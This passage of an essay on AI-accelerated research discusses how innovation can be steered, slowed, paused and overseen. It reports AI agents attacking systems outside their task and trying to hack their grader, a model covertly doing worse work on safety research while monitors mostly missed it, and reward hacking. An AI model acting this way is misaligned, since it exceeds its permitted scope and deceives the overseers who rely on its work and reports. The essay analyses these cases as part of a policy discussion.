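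The pilot survey will not settle much by itself either. If a threefold acceleration comes before 2029, the result will favour the experts' 20 percent forecast over the superforecasters' 8 percent by 2.5 to 1. If none comes, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.15 to 1. It would take dozens of such questions to show which group is better at this kind of forecast.

The fact that several forecasters made the same mistake is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them extended the same time-horizon data and then revised their dates after the same report. Their low forecasts for 2026 may reflect a single error about how much AI would help researchers, and they may since have corrected or overcorrected it.

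The record of past forecasts supports wide ranges. People who study AI full time have moved their central dates by about three years in each direction within 20 months, so a confident forecast of a single year deserves little trust. Forecasts of explosive economic growth can't be checked yet, because none of the predicted dates has arrived.

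## Judge whether people can steer what machines invent

Most forecasts of the transition assume that nobody deliberately changes its course. People could try to influence which inventions researchers look for, how fast the inventions arrive, or what goals the machines doing the research pursue. Succeeding at one doesn't guarantee succeeding at the others. A government might persuade companies to use AI for medicine instead of weapons, but new drugs might still arrive faster than hospitals can test them, or the AI systems doing the research might report better results than they found.

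### How profit directs research

Companies mostly look for inventions they can sell. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) gives two reasons a tool for one group of workers can be worth more than a tool for another. More people may be able to use it (the market size effect), or the work it improves may fetch a higher price (the price effect).

Suppose a region has 900 nurses, who each do work worth $80,000 a year, and 100 surgeons, who each do work worth $400,000. A company can develop either a tool that makes the nurses 10 percent more productive or one that does the same for the surgeons. The nurses' tool would be worth $7.2 million a year and the surgeons' tool $4 million, so the company chooses the nurses' tool. If rising demand for operations then doubles the price of a surgeon's work, the surgeons' tool would be worth $8 million a year, and the company would switch to it.

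A shortage of surgeons means fewer people can use the tool, but it also raises the price of their work. If half of them retire and the price doubles, the two effects cancel out and the tool is still worth $4 million. If nobody else can operate, the price more than doubles and research shifts towards tools for surgeons. If nurses can take over many operations, the price less than doubles and research shifts away from surgeons. Research therefore shifts towards scarce workers when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below one, and towards plentiful workers when it is above one.

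This theory can explain why graduates' pay has risen while their numbers have grown. In Acemoglu's *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, an increase in the supply of skilled workers at first lowers their pay relative to that of unskilled workers. But the larger market attracts inventions that make skilled workers more productive, and their relative pay can end up higher than it started.

A technology that is ahead can also attract the research that keeps it ahead. Hémous and Olsen (2021), in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, describe a model in which researchers can improve either clean energy or fossil fuels. If each improvement is small and research is equally productive in both, the profit from clean research relative to fossil fuel research is roughly

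(A_clean / A_fossil)^(σ−1)

where each A is a level of technology and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the labour used in the two industries. If σ is 3 and fossil fuel technology is twice as good, fossil fuel research is four times as profitable. Researchers keep choosing it, and its lead grows.

A government can reverse this by making clean research a little more than four times as profitable. If it waits until fossil fuel technology is four times as good, it has to make clean research sixteen times as profitable. Waiting also slows growth for longer, because researchers spend more years improving the worse technology. Once clean energy is ahead, the government can stop paying, and if the two are close enough substitutes, emissions still fall in the long run.

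### Helping workers or replacing them

In the nursing example, a tool that makes a nurse 10 percent more productive is worth $8,000 a year, while a machine that does the nurse's whole job is worth up to $80,000. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that businesses and researchers have too much incentive to automate work and too little to help the people doing it. The paper suggests tax breaks or research funding for AI that complements workers, such as tools that help teachers adapt lessons to each pupil.

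Benchmarks direct research too. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) points out that economists usually explain the direction of research by prices and policy, and seldom consider leaderboards or what journals publish. If a medical benchmark scores only what an AI does alone, developers who want a high score will build an AI that works alone. Scoring a doctor and an AI together rewards an AI that asks the doctor when it needs help. Changing a benchmark costs far less than a national subsidy, though companies will still build what customers pay for.

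In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask when a society should prefer inventions that raise the demand for labour. Suppose one invention would give the owners of companies an extra $10 million and workers nothing, while another would give workers $6 million and owners nothing. If the government can move money between them without losing any, it should choose the first invention and transfer $6 million to workers, which leaves the owners $4 million better off. But if half of any money it moves is lost, even taking the owners' whole $10 million would give workers only $5 million, so workers do better with the second invention.

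The case for steering is strongest where taxes and benefits work badly. Korinek and Stiglitz also found that steering helps more at first as machines reduce the value of labour, but past a certain point redistribution works better, because tools for workers can no longer raise wages by much. They suggest that research should then aim directly at human well-being instead of at making workers more productive.

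It is also hard to predict which inventions will help workers. A coding assistant makes programmers more productive at first, but a later version may do the job without them.

Cheap machine research could make innovation easier to steer. If a treatment for a rare disease would earn $5 million and the research costs $50 million, no company will pay for it. If AI cuts the cost to $1 million, a company might, and so might a charity if the patients can't pay. But the treatment still needs clinical trials, and if chips are scarce, the charity has to outbid companies that want them for more profitable work.

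A sharp transition would make it harder to redirect research after one technology has taken the lead. If that lead doubles every four years and a parliament takes two years to pass a subsidy, the lead grows 1.4-fold in that time and, with σ at 3, the subsidy needed to redirect research doubles. If machines make research eight times as fast, the lead grows 16-fold in those two years and the subsidy needed rises 256-fold.

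### Developing protection first

A society that can't prevent a dangerous invention may still be able to develop protection against it before it arrives. Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development in 2002. He argued that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger, even if both will exist eventually. For example, governments could pay for fast vaccine production before AI makes it easy to design a new virus.

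Companies tend to spend too little on protection because they can't charge everyone who benefits. An air filter that stops an infection in one office also protects people who never enter the building. Public money can make up the shortfall, but research meant to protect people can often be used to harm them too. For example, an AI that finds security flaws helps both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them.

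Speeding up all research equally can leave people less safe. Suppose a dangerous invention is ten years of research away, and protection against it needs seven years of research plus a year to manufacture and install. The protection arrives two years before the danger. If AI makes research ten times as fast but doesn't speed up manufacturing and installation, the danger arrives in one year and the protection in 1.7 years.

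Ord expects a similar imbalance if AI rapidly improves itself. Capabilities might grow faster than safety research, and too fast for companies to think through what they are building or for society to respond. Larger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.

### Whether technology follows its own path

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI workers, argued in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that people have little say in where technology goes, and that an invention arrives soon after the earlier inventions it depends on. Its founders include Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who helped to estimate the returns to software research. The company's evidence is that separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that civilisations without contact developed many of the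 same technologies. It expects AI that replaces workers to be more productive than AI that assists them, and therefore to prevail. Mechanize would profit from that outcome, but its historical evidence deserves an answer.

Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are replaceable, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a government changes the prices for everyone. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, so the world would have had telephones without Bell. Both men were working on the same commercial problem, how to send more messages down a telegraph wire, and Acemoglu's theory also predicts that inventors who face the same prices will look for the same things. Historians also know far more about technologies that people built than about those they decided not to build, which makes restraint look rarer than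 it was.

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the belief in a fixed path depends more on how people read history than on technical knowledge of AI. In the early twentieth century, for example, the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal extraction into a general law of acceleration and predicted that progress would head straight for infinity by 2025. Fisher and Severini also note that the belief can help make itself true. If every company thinks a rival will soon build transformative AI, each has a reason to build it first.

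Solar power is a good example of a technology that governments redirected. In 2000 Germany began guaranteeing solar producers twenty years of prices well above the market rate. Other countries introduced similar schemes, manufacturers expanded, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent during the 2010s. In many places solar power can now compete without support, as the model that Hémous and Olsen describe would predict. Mechanize could reply that solar panels would have become cheap eventually, but making them cheap sooner changes the outcome because carbon dioxide builds up in the meantime.

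The US government failed to steer the development of encryption. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls but let officials with legal authority obtain the key. It also restricted exports of strong encryption. Few customers wanted a telephone that officials could listen in on, and programmers abroad could write their own encryption software. By 2000 the government had given up on the chip and lifted most of the export limits.

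Governments succeeded with solar power by paying for something customers wanted, but they couldn't restrict encryption because anyone with a computer could copy it. AI has features of both. AI algorithms are as easy to copy as encryption software, but only a few companies have enough chips to train the most capable models. So governments have a better chance of influencing those companies than of controlling a model that anyone can download.

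### Slowing down

Even if machines eventually make the same inventions, people may benefit from getting them later. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that adopting a transformative technology gradually can be best when its harms are uncertain and the companies using it don't bear all of them.

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to show how a dangerous one might go wrong. Current models do show this, so he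 believes studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, to give itself time to improve security and alignment (making the model act as people intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work hasn't progressed enough by then. The company also said it would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

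The training delay probably gains very little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the January run can start with better methods than a November run would have used.

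Waiting before using a new model gains more, especially if companies do so with every model. The table gives the project's median estimates for waits repeated throughout the takeoff. Amodei has proposed that the law require the longer wait.

| Wait before using each new model for research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
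| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These gains are still well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. Gould and Bostock reached the same conclusion for superintelligence. All the estimates come from the AI Futures model, which did not predict Anthropic's recent acceleration, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But their ranking is probably right, because the training delay happens once and lets most research continue, while a wait affects every new model.

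A wait also slows research more when progress is fast. With a 14-day wait, researchers always use AI that is at least two weeks old. If AI doubles in efficiency once a year, two-week-old AI is about 3 percent less efficient than the newest. If it doubles every month, the gap is more than a quarter, and if it doubles every two weeks, the gap is half. A fixed wait would therefore slow research only slightly in a gradual transition but substantially in a sharp one, provided companies still kept to it when it slowed them most.

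Companies could also find ways around the rule. Amodei's proposal covers models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might release many small improvements and call none of them significant. In his estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement. Evaluators inside the companies could check for this, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with some. But Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three proposals by members of Congress (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act) that would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

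### Competitors who don't slow down

Scientists have sometimes agreed to limit their own research. Before a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at the conference they agreed on safety rules for resuming them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites this precedent but warns that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

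Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal. But President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted the United States to win, and Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a Cold War tactic. Amodei himself opposes a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so he considers six weeks a substantial concession.

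An American slowdown might also slow China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't learn from American ones. Chinese companies train on the output of American models, buy the same training data later for less, and adopt methods that others have already tested. If American companies waited longer to release finished models, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might stay about the same. Limiting the computing power or AI that American companies use for research would probably shrink their lead but not eliminate it.

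If American companies have a seven-month lead and halve their speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, China catches up after 14 months. By then, American companies are seven months behind their old schedule, which gives them seven extra months for safety work. If having less to copy slows Chinese companies by a quarter, catching up takes 28 months and the United States gains 14 months for safety work.

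That would provide the extra year Amodei wants, but Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project has also proposed that the United States and China jointly pause frontier development for a couple of years, with checks against cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the political side of that plan to a fairy tale.

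Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a more limited step, in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and it would lose only the time it spent waiting for a response. However, it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and Irving accepts that companies don't usually act on such evidence.

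A sharp transition strengthens the objection from competition. When progress is slow, a company three months behind a rival may lose some customers. If AI research moves ten times as fast, those three months amount to two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Governments might also learn about the acceleration late, because most of the research happens in private. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares the public to someone by the road who sees one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300, and barely notices the difference.

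### What machine researchers aim at

Subsidies and waiting periods are of limited use if machine researchers don't pursue the goals people give them, a problem Christiano raised in his 2014 essay on machine intelligence. Until now, only people have deliberately shaped the future of society, so even a harmful invention has served some person's purpose. When machines make most of the decisions, progress will serve human values only if people build machines that share those values or act in people's interests. Christiano allowed that machines might have other worthwhile values, but they might also use their influence to take society in directions people care little about.

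A machine can learn the wrong aim by accident, because developers reward what they can measure. Suppose they train an AI to design drugs and score each design with a program that predicts how well the drug will work. The AI may learn to find molecules that the program overrates. Amodei writes that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that a group of more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

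OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16 percent on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The model had ethical doubts when its performance dropped, but it didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. If a company relied on such a model for all its research, capabilities would advance faster than safety even if both received the same number of chips.

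People could use other AI systems to watch for such behaviour. Zvi reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants trustworthy AI systems to monitor the rest and stay more capable than any untrustworthy ones. Barak doesn't think this will succeed on the current path. It would require limiting how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to do that.

Speed matters here because each AI helps build the next. Ord warns that a single AI with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Accidental errors can also add up. If each round has a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody catches, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 10 percent after five rounds and 64 percent after fifty. In a gradual transition, people might have a year to examine each model before it helps build another, but in a sharp one they would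 have to rely mostly on AI to check the models.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control of innovation even if no AI rebels. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Workers can strike and taxpayers can protest, which gives people some power even where their formal rights are weak. If machines do the work and produce the tax revenue, institutions have less reason to serve people.

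The losses can reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI that produces most news and entertainment can influence what voters want. Each decision to replace a person may look sensible, because a company that keeps slower human managers loses customers to one that doesn't. Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who observes that organisations with very different goals all end up giving more of themselves over to AI.

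A research manager might let AI first write the code, then choose the experiments, and later set the budget, because it does each job better than people do. The manager can still overrule the AI, but may no longer understand the work well enough to know when they should. Alpöge is already in a similar position with parts of the Riemann proof.

But institutions also serve people for reasons other than needing their labour. Retired people do no paid work but still have considerable political power because they vote and own property. An AI that faithfully served each citizen could also explain new laws and warn when one threatened that citizen's interests. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that people would lose bargaining power. It is less certain that people would lose control as a result, since they could use their votes to protect their position while they still have influence.

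A slower transition doesn't solve this problem as reliably as it solves the others. If the transition took thirty years, people would have time to write new laws, but they might get used to each small loss of control and never see a reason to act. They would be more likely to notice the change if it took three years, but machines could be making most of the important decisions before any law took effect. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to obtain reports on how much of their research AI companies have automated. Such reports would be more useful if they also listed the decisions people had stopped making.
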